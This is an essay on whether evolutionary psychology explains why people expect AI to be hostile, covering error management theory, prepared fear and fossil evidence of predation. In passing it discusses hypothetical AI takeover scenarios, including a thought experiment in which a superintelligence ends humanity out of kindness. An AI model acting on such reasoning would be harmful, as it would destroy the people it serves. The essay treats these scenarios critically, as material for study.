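# Why people expect artificial intelligence to be hostile: evolutionary explanations and their limits

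## The evolutionary argument about fear of AI

Evolutionary explanations of the fear of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that people inherited a tendency to suspect danger and now apply it to an unfamiliar kind of intelligence. According to these explanations, human ancestors lived among predators and rival groups, and those who were quicker to suspect danger left more descendants. Most writers who offer them add that the suspicion is a mistake, since AI systems never had to fight for mates or territory and so lack the drives that such a history produces.

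Versions of the argument have circulated since at least 2015, when the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, took up Pinker's point and attributed the fear of AI to a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in 2019, and *Does AI Dream of Domination?* (2025) restates the idea that AI systems have never been through the life-or-death selection that shaped human desires and aversions.

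### Malice, competition and indifference

"Fear of AI" covers several expectations, which writers on both sides tend to conflate. Some people expect malice, which is hostility in the strict sense of a disposition to harm someone as an opponent. In the *Terminator* films, for example, a military computer network decides that humanity is its enemy and tries to exterminate it. An evolutionary explanation based on ancestral enemies fits this expectation well, because raiding parties did intend harm, and people who assumed so on thin evidence were sometimes right.

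Others expect competition. Stephen Hawking told *Wired* in November 2017 that he feared AI would replace humans, as a new form of life that outperforms them. This could happen without AI being hostile to anyone, just as a translator can lose clients to cheaper software that has no attitude towards her. Ancestral groups competed for land and food, so evolution may influence how she feels about the loss, but she can also check her invoices to see how much work she is losing. Psychologists who use Integrated Threat Theory would call hers a "realistic" threat, one to tangible resources, as opposed to a "symbolic" threat to a group's values or identity. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) applies that distinction to AI and lists jobs, energy and human existence among the resources at stake.

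An inherited alertness to enemies does not obviously explain why someone would expect an AI to harm people through indifference. Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a future in which humans die because an AI destroys their habitat. Nothing in that scenario resembles an enemy, since the AI is not hostile to people, who are only in the way of its projects. Someone who expects this outcome has more likely followed an argument about what a powerful system would do in pursuit of its goals.

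The evolutionary argument may imply that people fear a malicious AI too much and an indifferent one too little. A contributor to Edge, an online forum for scientists and other intellectuals, observed that for most of evolutionary time, the threats people could avoid came from things of roughly human size that wanted to hurt them, and people became fairly good at recognising these threats. Infection also killed people, but without any intent, and they reduced the risk without understanding it, through disgust, social norms and religious observance. The contributor concluded that humans are bad at spotting what to fear.

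Even a complete psychological explanation of why people fear a malicious AI would not address the case for worrying about an indifferent one. A reply to Shermer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made roughly this objection, saying that his argument had "little or nothing to do with" the problems that AI safety researchers study.

### Adaptation, mismatch, and two kinds of "because"

An adaptation is a trait that natural selection built up over many generations because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. Many traits are not adaptations. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, not because redness helped anyone survive or reproduce. Fear of AI cannot be an adaptation, because AI is too recent for selection to have acted on people's reactions to it. The evolutionary argument is that AI now triggers an older adaptation, wariness of unknown people and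 animals.

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped in past environments works badly in a new one. For example, a craving for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce but is harmful now that it is easy to get. Traits can also outlast the conditions that favoured them. Richard Coss found that several populations of California ground squirrels still recognise snakes after more than 300,000 years with little or no selection to do so. Psychologists have already applied the idea of mismatch to AI, including Lim, Yong and Tan in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*.

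Showing that something is a mismatch also requires evidence about the present, though. The sugar example is convincing because doctors can measure the damage. A fear of AI misfires only if AI is safe, or at least safer than the frightened person supposes. Evidence about human ancestors can't establish that, so people have to examine AI itself.

Biologists also separate how a response works from why it evolved, and the two explanations do not compete. In 1961, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made "proximate" and "ultimate" causes the standard terms for them. The proximate cause of a person sweating on a high ledge is that she sees the drop and her nervous system activates her sweat glands. The ultimate cause, if the usual account is right, is that ancestors who kept away from edges lived longer.

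The Los Angeles Times op-ed *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020) offers a proximate explanation. People expect objects to move only when something touches them, but they expect other people to move when they please. They are astonished when a ball starts rolling by itself, but not when a man gets up from the couch and heads for the refrigerator. A robot is presumably unsettling because it is an object that behaves like a person. This explanation could be correct even if predators had nothing to do with the fear, or it could describe how an ancient wariness of predators operates. An experiment showing that people flinch at a robot would be compatible with either possibility.

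That gap between "how" and "why" is one reason critics have long complained that evolutionary psychologists tell stories nobody can test. *Evolutionary Psychology is Falsifiable* (Costello, Crosby and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view. When applied to fear of AI, the complaint is at least a useful warning that the historical claim needs evidence beyond the fact that people are afraid.

### "Irrational AI-nxiety"

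*Irrational AI-nxiety*, published in the online magazine Quillette in December 2017, states the whole account most directly. Its author writes as a psychologist and cites a college class in neural-network modelling as training in AI. The article criticises Hawking and Elon Musk, who had called AI a fundamental risk to human civilisation. The author replies that very smart people can be very wrong, and attributes their "paranoia" to a bias that evolution left in human psychology.

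The essay first argues that greater intelligence does not make animals more aggressive. Pandas, three-toed sloths and baleen whales are all vastly smarter than wasps and centipedes, but they are not more violent. The essay concedes that predators tend to be smarter than their prey, but only because hunting is harder than grazing. This answers the idea that an intelligent machine must be aggressive, but it does not really answer Hawking. In the passage the essay quotes, he worried that AI would outperform people and replace them, which it could do without being aggressive.

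The author argues that before there were courts and states, violence was a common way to settle disputes and a profitable way to acquire things, so people outside one's own group were always a potential threat. An abandoned campsite or a dropped tool meant that outsiders were nearby, so natural selection would have favoured people who were wary of such small clues. The fear should also have grown with the strangers' apparent strength. The tracks of twenty people would be more alarming than the tracks of one, and a sophisticated weapon more alarming than a fishing pole. The author suggests that this may be why "strong" AI in particular worries people, since it would be the most formidable stranger. This is the most testable idea in the essay, because it implies that fear should rise with a system's apparent capability and not only with its strangeness.

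Because the strangers at a campsite are human, the author asks whether people extend the same bias to non-human minds such as AI. The evidence comes from beliefs about aliens and ghosts. Hostile aliens in science fiction abduct people, enslave them and plunder their planet, which is what people have always feared from other groups of people. The author finds it absurdly self-centred to assume that any intelligent species must want what humans want and would cross interstellar space to get it. Tales of alien abduction are also mostly frightening, whereas people who believe in psychics and faith healers tend to hold happy beliefs about them. The author attributes this difference to psychics and faith healers being part of the human ingroup.

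Ghosts are a clearer example. In almost every ghost story, death turns an ordinary person into a remorseless psychopath but leaves memory, language and perception intact. There is no reason to expect this, since thousands of people have come close to death, often traumatically, without turning into monsters. Ghosts have no needs and nobody can injure them, yet they are obsessed with the living. The author thinks people assign a ghost sinister motives because it stands outside their natural and social world, so its purposes are unknown and therefore suspect.

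This evidence is only suggestive. Storytellers choose frightening ghosts because frightening stories sell, and the author admits that fictional aliens are not always sinister. Other writers group ghosts and aliens together without treating them as hostile. Scientific American's *Why People Believe Invisible Agents Control the World* lists ghosts and aliens with gods and angels, which many believers expect to help them. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Alien megastructures' debunked. Why are we so quick to assume it's aliens?*, the psychologist Christopher French also pairs aliens with ghosts, but his point is that people assume some intelligence lies behind anything odd. People would have to make a further assumption to see that intelligence as an enemy.

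The author explains the persistence of the fear as a mismatch: human minds evolved in a past that had neither safe glass catwalks nor "benign AIs". Visitors who step onto the glass catwalk over the Grand Canyon therefore get sweaty palms, although they are completely safe. The comparison assumes that AI is benign. Engineers can calculate how much load a sheet of glass will bear, and in the rest of the essay the author tries to provide something equivalent for machines.

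One evolutionary argument against expecting AI to be hostile compares it to dogs. Blind evolutionary forces shaped most animals, but people shaped dogs to serve them, and made them in some ways both smarter and tamer. The argument is that people will shape AI to serve them too, and that aggression does not automatically accompany intelligence. Aggression is a complicated mechanism that selection takes thousands or millions of years to produce, and it lasts only while it stays useful. An immensely powerful AI could therefore have the ambitions of a sloth, since its makers will choose its emotions, and even if they let it "evolve" they will decide what counts as success. A further argument addresses readers who still doubt that an artificial mind could differ so much from a human one. Some human groups are hundreds of times more violent than others because of their environment, not their genes.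 If people can become peaceable by being born in the right society, an AI could presumably do the same.

The essay ends more modestly than it begins, with the author "cautiously optimistic" about AI. The author recalls that experts in the 1950s expected computers to walk and understand speech very soon, and doubts that anyone knows enough psychology and engineering to predict the future of AI. As support for the essay's argument, the author divides AI into systems that resemble bits of the nervous system and "can do almost nothing", and systems that do not resemble it and do amazing things. This claim was already out of date, because AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on neural networks, as do today's leading AI systems.

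Quillette also ran essays on the other side, including *Rational AI-nxiety* and *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety* (2018). The 2018 essay calls it a strawman to reduce the worry to fear of the unknown, and borrows a thought experiment from the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In it, people build a perfectly moral superintelligence, which studies them and finds that suffering weighs more than happiness and that living creatures almost never reach even a neutral balance between the two. It also knows that nobody suffers from not existing, which humans cannot appreciate because evolution gave them a bias in favour of existence. So it ends humanity out of kindness. One can reject this weighing of suffering against happiness, and the essay admits that it is the hardest part to prove. But the machine is neither malicious nor indifferent, so getting over a fear of strangers does not refute its reasoning.

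### The argument in six premises

Different writers emphasise different parts of the argument. Put together, with the steps that they usually leave implicit, it comes to this:

1. Natural selection favoured treating ambiguous signs as threats.
2. Unfamiliar agents were among the things that people treated this way, because predators and rival groups killed people.
3. People perceive AI as such an agent.
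4. They therefore expect hostility from it, whatever the evidence.
5. AI lacks the drives that made predators and rival groups dangerous.
6. The expectation of hostility is therefore unfounded.

An agent, here, is something that acts in pursuit of goals, or that people perceive as doing so.

The premises can fail separately, and they need different kinds of evidence. Biologists and anthropologists can investigate what killed human ancestors, and how selection acts on a cautious animal, without studying AI. Even if they confirm the evolutionary history, it doesn't apply to AI if people today see a chatbot as a tool, like a calculator. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites earlier research for the claim that people perceive AIs as an outgroup, a group other than their own. That is close to what the argument needs, but most people deal with members of other groups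 every day without fearing for their lives.

The argument also depends heavily on the claim that people expect AI to be hostile "whatever the evidence". A person might at first distrust AI as she would a stranger, then change her mind as she learns more. Evolution would then explain her initial distrust but not what she now believes. A weaker premise, that people expect more hostility than the evidence warrants, is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion.

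The evolutionary argument could be right about people and still be wrong that AI lacks the relevant drives. Evolution is only one possible source of a dangerous disposition. Another is deliberate design, and the 2018 Quillette essay predicts that armed forces will build the first general AI and will build it for domination. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will act on AI systems too and make them selfish, which *The Selfish Machine* disputes. If either prediction came true, people who expected AI to be hostile would be right, whatever had led them to expect it.

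The final step depends heavily on the claim about drives. Without that claim, the reasoning would resemble that of a parody published nine months before the Quillette essay. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) purports to prove that machines larger than humans cannot exist. It argues that human ancestors had good reason to fear anyone bigger than themselves, because large people could coerce others and steal their mates, and that human psychology has had little time to change since. It concludes that belief in very large machines comes from evolution, not evidence, and must therefore be false.

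## Why natural selection can favour false alarms

The first premise of the evolutionary argument is that natural selection favoured treating ambiguous signs as threats. This is not obvious, because an animal that keeps running from nothing wastes energy and has less time to eat. The usual defence is that running from nothing does little harm, while failing to run from a predator can be fatal. The arithmetic supports this, but it justifies cautious behaviour much more clearly than it explains fearful beliefs.

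### The smoke detector principle

Most people tolerate a smoke detector that goes off when toast burns, because a detector that ignored burning toast might also ignore a fire. In 1994 the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the biologist George Williams applied this "smoke detector principle" to the body's defences, such as coughing, vomiting and panic. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse worked out when an animal should use such a defence.

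In his example, an impala hears a noise behind a bush that is too loud for a mouse but may not be a lion. Running costs the impala some energy, c, whether or not a lion is there. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion, but if one attacks, the impala suffers a much greater loss, L. If the probability of an attack is p, staying costs p × L on average. Running is therefore the better choice whenever p × L is greater than c, which is the same as:

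p > c / L

Suppose that running uses 1 unit of energy and an attack does harm equivalent to 200 units. The impala should then run whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If it runs from 200 noises that each carry exactly that risk, on average 199 flights will be false alarms. The 200 flights use 200 units, which equals the harm from the one attack avoided, so the impala breaks even. At any higher risk it gains by running, although it will still usually be running from nothing. Nesse used more lopsided figures, 300 kilocalories for a flight and 300,000 for an attack, which give 999 false alarms in every 1,000 flights at the threshold. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, a page on his website, he recalls that he "could not at first believe" his calculations.

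The rule assumes that running always works. If it works only sometimes, L has to be the harm that running prevents. That harm is smaller, so the impala should run only when the risk is higher.

The 199 in 200 figure also applies only to noises that barely justify running. When noises are much more alarming, more of the flights are escapes from real lions. To estimate the overall share of false alarms, Nesse modelled cues from danger and harmless cues as two overlapping bell curves. In one version, an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a flight, one cue in ten comes from real danger, and the averages of the two curves are two standard deviations apart. An animal that follows the rule then runs from 91% of harmless cues, and 89% of all its flights are false alarms. If sharper senses put the averages four standard deviations apart, 65% of flights are still false alarms.

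These percentages are illustrative, not measured. Nesse could not find data on how far real and false cues overlap for any biological defence, though he noted that the overlap must usually be modest, because people's alarms do not go off constantly. Medicine provides better evidence. Doctors routinely give drugs that suppress coughing, fever and pain, and most patients come to no harm, which suggests that much of the response was unnecessary in those cases. But the defences are sometimes needed. A patient who takes codeine for a cough can develop pneumonia, and people born unable to feel pain die in early adulthood.

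Psychologists have extended the same reasoning from bodily defences to judgements. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, proposed that when one kind of error has done more harm than another over evolutionary history, selection favours minds that make the less harmful error more often. A "false positive" is seeing something that is not there, such as a snake where there is only a stick, and a "false negative" is missing something that is. Their first examples came from courtship. They argued that men overestimate women's sexual interest because a missed opportunity reduced a male ancestor's reproductive success more than a rejection did, and that women underestimate men's commitment because a deserted mother had to raise a child alone.

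The theory therefore does not imply that people are fearful in general. Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue in *The Paranoid Optimist* that people tend to overestimate dangers from outside but also overestimate what they can achieve by their own efforts. For example, people think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers. Even for snakes, the direction of the bias depends on which error does more harm overall. Where snakes are rare and their bites mild, natural selection would favour ignoring them.

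False alarms can also be harmful. Neuberg, Kenrick and Schaller (2011), in *Human threat management systems*, point out that an animal busy protecting itself burns calories and puts off feeding, mating and caring for its young, so permanent vigilance would be disastrous. A person who wrongly suspects a companion can lose an ally. The first premise is well supported for dangers like predators, where a false alarm meant a short run and a miss could mean death. Applying it to anything else requires an argument that the harms were similarly unequal.

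### How strong a cue has to be

To use the rule, the impala needs the probability of an attack after it has heard the noise. That depends on how common lions are and how strongly the noise indicates one. Statisticians measure the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the noise is when a lion is there than when none is. A ratio of 1 means that the noise is no evidence of whether a lion is there.

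By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after a cue are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so the threshold probability c / L corresponds to odds of c / (L − c). If "prior" stands for the probability of danger before the noise, running pays when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − prior) / prior) × c / (L − c)

With costs of 1 and 200, the last fraction is 1/199. If lions are behind 1 bush in 1,000, the odds against one are 999 to 1, and 999 divided by 199 is about 5. Running is therefore worthwhile if the noise is at least about five times as likely with a lion there as without one. If lions are behind 1 bush in 100,000, the noise must be about 500 times as likely.

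| Chance of a predator before the cue | Loss from an attack (running costs 1) | How many times likelier the cue must be under danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | about 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | about 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | about 5 |

The first two rows give a hypothetical numerical example of an evolutionary mismatch. A person's ancestors lived with the risks in the first row, but she is walking in a city park with the risks in the second. She has inherited a tendency to run from any rustle that is five times more likely when a predator is near than when none is. For her ancestors, such a rustle raised the chance of a predator to about 1 in 200. In the park it raises the chance to only about 1 in 20,000, so by running she loses 1 unit, a hundred times the 0.01 units she can expect to save.

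Something like this probably happens with snakes. Nesse notes that many people with snake phobias live in cities, where they almost never see a snake. Mismatch can also leave people with too little fear. In *Ancestral Threats vs. Modern Threats*, Bennett (2019) contrasts ancient hazards such as snakes, heights, darkness and strangers with new ones such as ionising radiation, car accidents and chain saws. Haselton and Nettle point out that people need less evidence to learn to fear snakes and spiders than to learn to fear guns, cars or electrical outlets, which are now much more dangerous.

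The third row of the table shows that rarity alone does not establish a mismatch. In that row, the danger is a hundred times rarer than it was for the ancestors but also a hundred times worse, so the old sensitivity is right again. To show that wariness of AI is a mismatch, a critic would need some estimate of how likely serious harm is, how bad it would be and how much would be lost by taking the precaution. People disagree widely about the likelihood and the severity. The loss depends on the precaution, since abandoning a useful technology gives up all its benefits and testing it gives up very few.

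A response that takes little effort is worth making at much lower risks. If the woman in the park could avoid an attack just by looking up, at a loss of 0.01 units, she should do so whenever the risk is above 1 in 20,000. The rustle that did not justify running would just about justify looking up.

The calculation becomes less useful when the possible loss is enormous. An animal can lose at most its own future and that of its relatives, which limits L. Someone who sets L at the extinction of humanity, or at infinity, can use the rule to justify almost any precaution against almost anything. Nesse calls the smoke detector principle a biological version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God. People who use the rule to decide policy face the wager's difficulties, which an impala does not, so they need independent reasons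 to take a particular catastrophe seriously.

### Acting on a danger without believing in it

Neither formula requires the impala to be wrong about anything. An impala that runs when there is a 0.5% chance of a predator in the bush could correctly judge that the bush is almost certainly empty. It runs because being attacked would be so much worse than running unnecessarily that even a small chance of attack justifies running.

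In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) base the main objection to error management theory on a distinction between biased behaviour, in which someone makes one kind of error more often than the other, and biased belief, which departs systematically from what the evidence supports. Their example is the actor George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose that 2% of women would welcome his advances, that he knows this exactly, and that a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that a 1% chance of success is enough to justify an approach. He will approach every woman he meets, and 98% of them will slap him. His beliefs are accurate, although an observer might conclude that he is deluded about his charms.

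McKay and Efferson think the original theorists, Haselton and Nettle, blurred this distinction by defining adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, the impala believes a lion is there whenever it runs, and Clooney believes that every woman in the bar wants him. McKay and Efferson say that if the theory is only about behaviour, it reduces to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which does not need an evolutionary explanation.

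People often take precautions against events they don't expect. Johnson and colleagues (2013) include the choice of how strong an earthquake a nuclear plant should withstand among the problems to which the logic of unequal errors applies. Engineers who design for a very strong earthquake don't necessarily expect one soon, and people don't consider their caution a bias.

McKay and Efferson also explain why a false belief would usually be a poor way to produce caution. Haselton and Nettle argued that it is safer to expect an approaching object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to estimate the arrival correctly and get out of the way early. An accurate belief is also useful for other decisions. An ancestor who correctly thought that a stranger was probably harmless could keep his distance and still trade with the stranger the next day, whereas one convinced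 that the stranger was an enemy might have attacked.

Defenders of the theory have two replies. One is that false beliefs can provide motivation, as Haselton and Buss argued in *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs* (2009). A man who overestimates a woman's interest has more reason to approach her and is less anxious about rejection, and his attention may even win her over. This is plausible for courtship but harder to apply to threats. Fear already gives an animal a strong motive to run, and a small chance of death can frighten even someone who estimates it correctly.

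The better reply is that animals may be unable to form accurate estimates. McKay and Efferson themselves suggest that the brain circuitry for accurate inference in every area of life could take too many resources to grow and run. If an animal is going to misjudge the odds anyway, selection should favour misjudging them in the safer direction. McKay and Efferson regard this as the truly new claim of error management theory, but it depends on a constraint that researchers have to demonstrate. In 2010 they could find no published account of the theory that mentioned this constraint.

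The disagreement matters for AI because an expectation of hostility is a belief about how AI will behave. The smoke detector principle could explain why someone wants an off switch, but she might want one even if she thought hostility very unlikely. *Evolving beliefs*, by Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, uses sport to make a similar distinction. Two opponents who each believe that they can win are both right, but if each believes that she will win, one of them is wrong. Likewise, believing that an AI could be hostile is different from believing that it will be.

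Beliefs are also hard to infer from behaviour. McKay and Efferson show that a person can become more cautious by raising her estimate of the danger's probability or of the damage it would do, or by becoming surer that one of the two errors is worse than the other. So a person who campaigns for strict controls on AI may expect it to be hostile, or may think hostility improbable but catastrophic. The evolutionary argument is about people who expect hostility, and support for controls does not show that someone expects it.

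### Experiments on choices and beliefs

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tested how much of people's caution comes from the costs they currently face. They ran a guessing game with 670 participants at the University of Zurich. A die roll set a hidden colour, which was red with probability one third and blue with probability two thirds. Each player received a private hint that was right 60% of the time, then guessed the colour and won or lost real money.

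In one version of the game, players won 3 Swiss francs for a right guess and lost 3 for a wrong one, so either error left them 6 francs worse off than guessing right. In the other version, the stakes doubled when the state was red, so missing red left them 12 francs worse off. Players guessed red 16.9% of the time in the first version and 58.8% of the time in the second.

A player could make that switch without changing any of her beliefs. After a red hint, the correct probability of red is three in seven, or about 43%, so blue is still more likely. If the two errors are equally bad, she should guess blue. If missing red is twice as bad as a false alarm, she should guess red whenever its probability is above one third, so she should guess red here even though she still thinks the answer is probably blue. Making a miss somewhat worse than a false alarm is enough to produce many more false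 alarms.

The researchers also tested for an inherited bias. In some sessions, the instructions described gains and losses in the red state as rewards and punishments, using wording such as "We will punish you" instead of "Your income falls". The researchers hoped this would suggest an unseen agent and trigger a supposed human readiness to detect agents. The wording had no detectable effect on guesses, so the experiment produced no evidence that an ancient bias affects choices, although it produced strong evidence that present costs do. As the researchers acknowledge, the wording may have been too weak a cue, and losing a few francs in a computer laboratory is much less threatening than meeting a predator.

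Other experiments come closer to measuring beliefs. In studies that Haselton and Nettle review, people received electric shocks while looking at pictures and then estimated how often each kind of picture had come with a shock. They overestimated this for snakes and spiders, but not for flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets, which do give people shocks. This looks like a distorted belief, because the participants were judging what had happened, not deciding whether to run. The distortion seems strongest in people who already fear the animal, although people with little fear also showed it when the experimenters included more snake pictures.

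Similarly, the psychologist John Neuhoff moved loudspeakers along cables and found that sounds getting louder seemed closer to listeners than equally distant sounds getting quieter. A sound that gets louder usually means that something is approaching. This error, too, affects what people perceive and not only how they act.

Even these results do not show whether selection favoured irrational beliefs. McKay and Efferson mention that people may be born with expectations that reflect their ancestors' experience. A person who already expects snakes to be dangerous, and sees only a few dozen pictures, could reasonably make a higher estimate than the pictures alone would justify. With enough further evidence, her estimate should approach the truth. If it did not, that would be better evidence of a bias in how she handles information.

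There is some evidence that people not only guard against threats but also misjudge them. This evidence concerns snakes, spiders and approaching sounds, and extending it to software would require a separate argument.

### How caution adjusts to context and experience

If people evolved to err towards false alarms because missing a danger was worse, they should be more easily alarmed when they are more vulnerable. Several studies have found this. Neuberg and colleagues report that Canadians who suddenly found themselves in the dark judged Iraqis to be less trustworthy but no less intelligent, particularly if they already saw the world as dangerous. Darkness apparently made them warier of harm without lowering their opinion of Iraqis in every respect.

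Fear has a similar effect. In an experiment that Haselton and Nettle describe, participants watched either a frightening or a romantic film clip and then looked at photographs of neutral faces. The experimenters told them that the people in the photographs were hiding an emotion. Participants who had seen the frightening clip saw more anger in the men's faces, especially those of men from other ethnic groups, but not more sexual arousal. As with the snake pictures, participants were reporting what they thought they saw, so fear affected their judgements. The effect also depended on a film they had just watched, which suggests that it did not come from a permanent conviction about other people.

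Experience changes the threshold too. Nesse points out that an animal that repeatedly meets a cue and suffers no harm can safely become less sensitive to it. Therapists rely on this when they treat phobias by exposing patients to the thing they fear. Brief exposures do not work, but exposures lasting from many minutes to hours reliably do, and a few sessions usually reduce a fear of snakes. Experience can therefore weaken even a fear that seems to have evolved.

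Experience can also make the alarm more sensitive, because each attack by a predator is evidence that predators are common. Nesse suggests that this is how panic disorder develops. A person has a panic attack for no external reason and reacts as if she had met a real danger, which makes another panic attack more likely. If she then stays at home for weeks, she doesn't find out that the street was safe. Someone who avoids AI because she distrusts it might similarly miss experiences that would reassure her. Using a harmless chatbot every day would probably reassure her about chatbots, but she would learn less from it about the rare or future dangers that worry many people.

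Efferson and colleagues also modelled how far a bias can keep a belief from the truth. Suppose a person is safe and keeps receiving hints about whether she is in danger. She thinks she reads 90% of the hints correctly, but because she is biased towards seeing danger, she reads only 80% correctly. If she begins by thinking danger is likely, she will on average become less worried as the hints accumulate. But once she puts the chance of danger below 1 in 8, the bias tends to push her estimate up again, so she never becomes as calm as she should be.

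With a stronger bias, her fear will tend to grow whatever its initial level. This happens if she thinks she reads 60% of the hints correctly but actually reads 40% or fewer correctly. The evolutionary argument requires a bias of roughly this strength to explain why people would expect hostility from AI "whatever the evidence". With a weaker bias, they would overestimate the danger but still change their minds in the right direction. The studies of snakes, sounds and faces show that threat judgements can err towards danger, but they did not test whether the error persists after a long run of evidence against it.

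## Predators and the detection of agents

People overestimate the danger from snakes and hear approaching sounds as closer than they are, which suggests that predators shaped human psychology. This can explain a fear of AI only if predators killed enough human ancestors for selection to favour wariness of them, and if the resulting defences respond to something that an AI system presents. Predators very likely did kill enough, although the fossil evidence is thinner than popular accounts suggest. The defences could plausibly respond to some robots, but much less plausibly to software.

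### What ate early humans

In *Meta-learning provides a robust framework to discern taxonomic carnivore agency*, Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which predators had left tooth marks on two fossil jaws of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. They trained image-recognition software on marks that lions, leopards, hyenas and crocodiles had left on bones. The best version identified the right animal for 85% of marks it had not been trained on. The software attributed both marks on one jaw to a leopard, with probabilities between 88% and 100%. For the only mark on the other jaw, a leopard was still the most likely candidate, but two methods gave probabilities of only 44% and 53%, below the 70% that the researchers had set as their standard for a reliable result. The method that gave 44% for a leopard gave 43% for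 a crocodile.

This kind of software can identify only the animals in its training data. One earlier program, whose options included wolves, gave a 75% probability that a wolf had bitten the second jaw, although no wolves lived there. The newer software's training data did not include sabre-toothed cats, so if one made any of the marks, the software would have attributed them to another animal.

IFLScience's *The first humans were hunted by leopards* quotes a companion paper on the same jaws, which concluded that *Homo habilis* "was still more of a prey than a predator". That conclusion depends on treating the two individuals as random representatives of their species, but according to Live Science's *Leopards ate our ancient human ancestors' faces, AI analysis reveals*, the researchers chose them because they were well preserved and clearly *Homo habilis*. Even a random sample of two jaws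 could not show how often leopards killed members of the species.

Tooth marks also don't show whether the animal that ate a body killed it. Daujeard, Geraads and colleagues (2016), in *Pleistocene Hominins as a Resource for Carnivores*, examined a 500,000-year-old human thigh bone from a Moroccan cave. They concluded that a hyena had probably crushed both ends soon after the person died, but could not tell whether it had hunted the person or found a corpse. Even lions scavenge. Pobiner, Pante and Keevil (2023), in *Early Pleistocene cut marked hominin fossil from Koobi Fora, Kenya*, note that lions kill 78% to 88% of their food in wooded country but only about 47% in the open.

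Pobiner and her co-authors describe carnivore damage on early hominin fossils as relatively uncommon. (Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.) A 2011 list had ten hominins with signs of predation from a period of almost six million years, and Pobiner and her co-authors add a handful of others. Pobiner was looking for bite marks on Kenyan fossils when she noticed what turned out to be cuts from a stone tool on a shin bone about 1.45 million years old. Of the 11 marks the team measured, nine were probably cuts and two were probably bites from a big cat. Another hominin presumably made the cuts, so hominins were eaten by other hominins as well as by predators.

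The shortage of chewed fossils doesn't show that predation was rare, because hominin fossils are scarce and some predators leave no bones behind. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* points out that snake attacks have left no trace in the fossil record. Researchers have therefore looked at living people and primates. The anthropologist Thomas Headland and the herpetologist Harry Greene reported that, in a group of 120 Agta hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, 26% of the adult men had survived an attack by a reticulated python. Pythons killed six people between 1934 and 1973. The Agta also ate pythons, and the Agta and the pythons both hunted deer, wild pigs and monkeys.

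Headland and Greene concluded that snakes could have been a serious danger to prehistoric people similar to the Agta in size and habits, according to Mongabay's *Giant snakes commonly attacked modern hunter gatherers in Philippines* (2011). The inference is reasonable, but National Geographic's *Meet the Agta* cautions that a survey of modern people cannot reveal how snakes and primates evolved together. Many biologists also think that predation is a major reason why primates live in groups, but *Cooperative rescue of a juvenile capuchin (Cebus imitator) from a Boa constrictor* acknowledges that they have documented few predation attempts.

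Predators almost certainly killed human ancestors in many places over millions of years. Nobody knows how often, but the rate need not have been high to affect evolution, since a small difference in survival can change a population if it persists for thousands of generations. It is harder to determine what kind of defence this selection produced.

### Prepared fear

In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution prepared people to learn certain fears. In his theory, people quickly learn to fear something that threatened their ancestors, such as a snake, after a bad experience with it or after seeing someone else's alarm, and the fear is hard to lose. The observation behind the theory, as Shapouri (2023) summarises it in *Ecological Threats to Human Survival*, is that phobias of spiders are common, while phobias of pyjamas are rare if they exist at all.

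A readiness to learn fears is more useful than a fixed fear, because dangers vary from place to place. In Nautilus' *How Evolution Designed Your Fear* (2017), the literary scholar Mathias Clasen observes that an Inuit child has no reason to fear tigers. He also cites a survey of 5,100 children in 44 countries, in which the most common fear was of "dangerous animals and insects". In an older study, suburban American children feared snakes, lions and tigers more than the traffic that adults had warned them about. This fits Seligman's theory, but children also meet many lions and tigers in stories, so the surveys can't separate the effects of evolution from those of culture.

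In the 1980s Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed videotapes to laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that were not afraid of snakes. They had edited the tapes so that another monkey seemed to panic at a toy snake, a toy crocodile, some flowers or a toy rabbit. The viewers became afraid of the snake and the crocodile but not of the flowers or the rabbit, although the other monkey's panic was the same in every tape.

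Mineka and the psychologist Arne Öhman combined preparedness with brain research in their 2001 theory of a "fear module". They proposed that a system centred on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, reacts to the appearance of an ancient threat before a person has consciously identified it. A glimpse of a snake can trigger a bodily defence, such as a racing heart, and very fast learning. They also thought that conscious reasoning has little influence on the module, so knowing a spider is harmless does not stop the reaction. If fear of AI came from a system like this, it might well persist "whatever the evidence".

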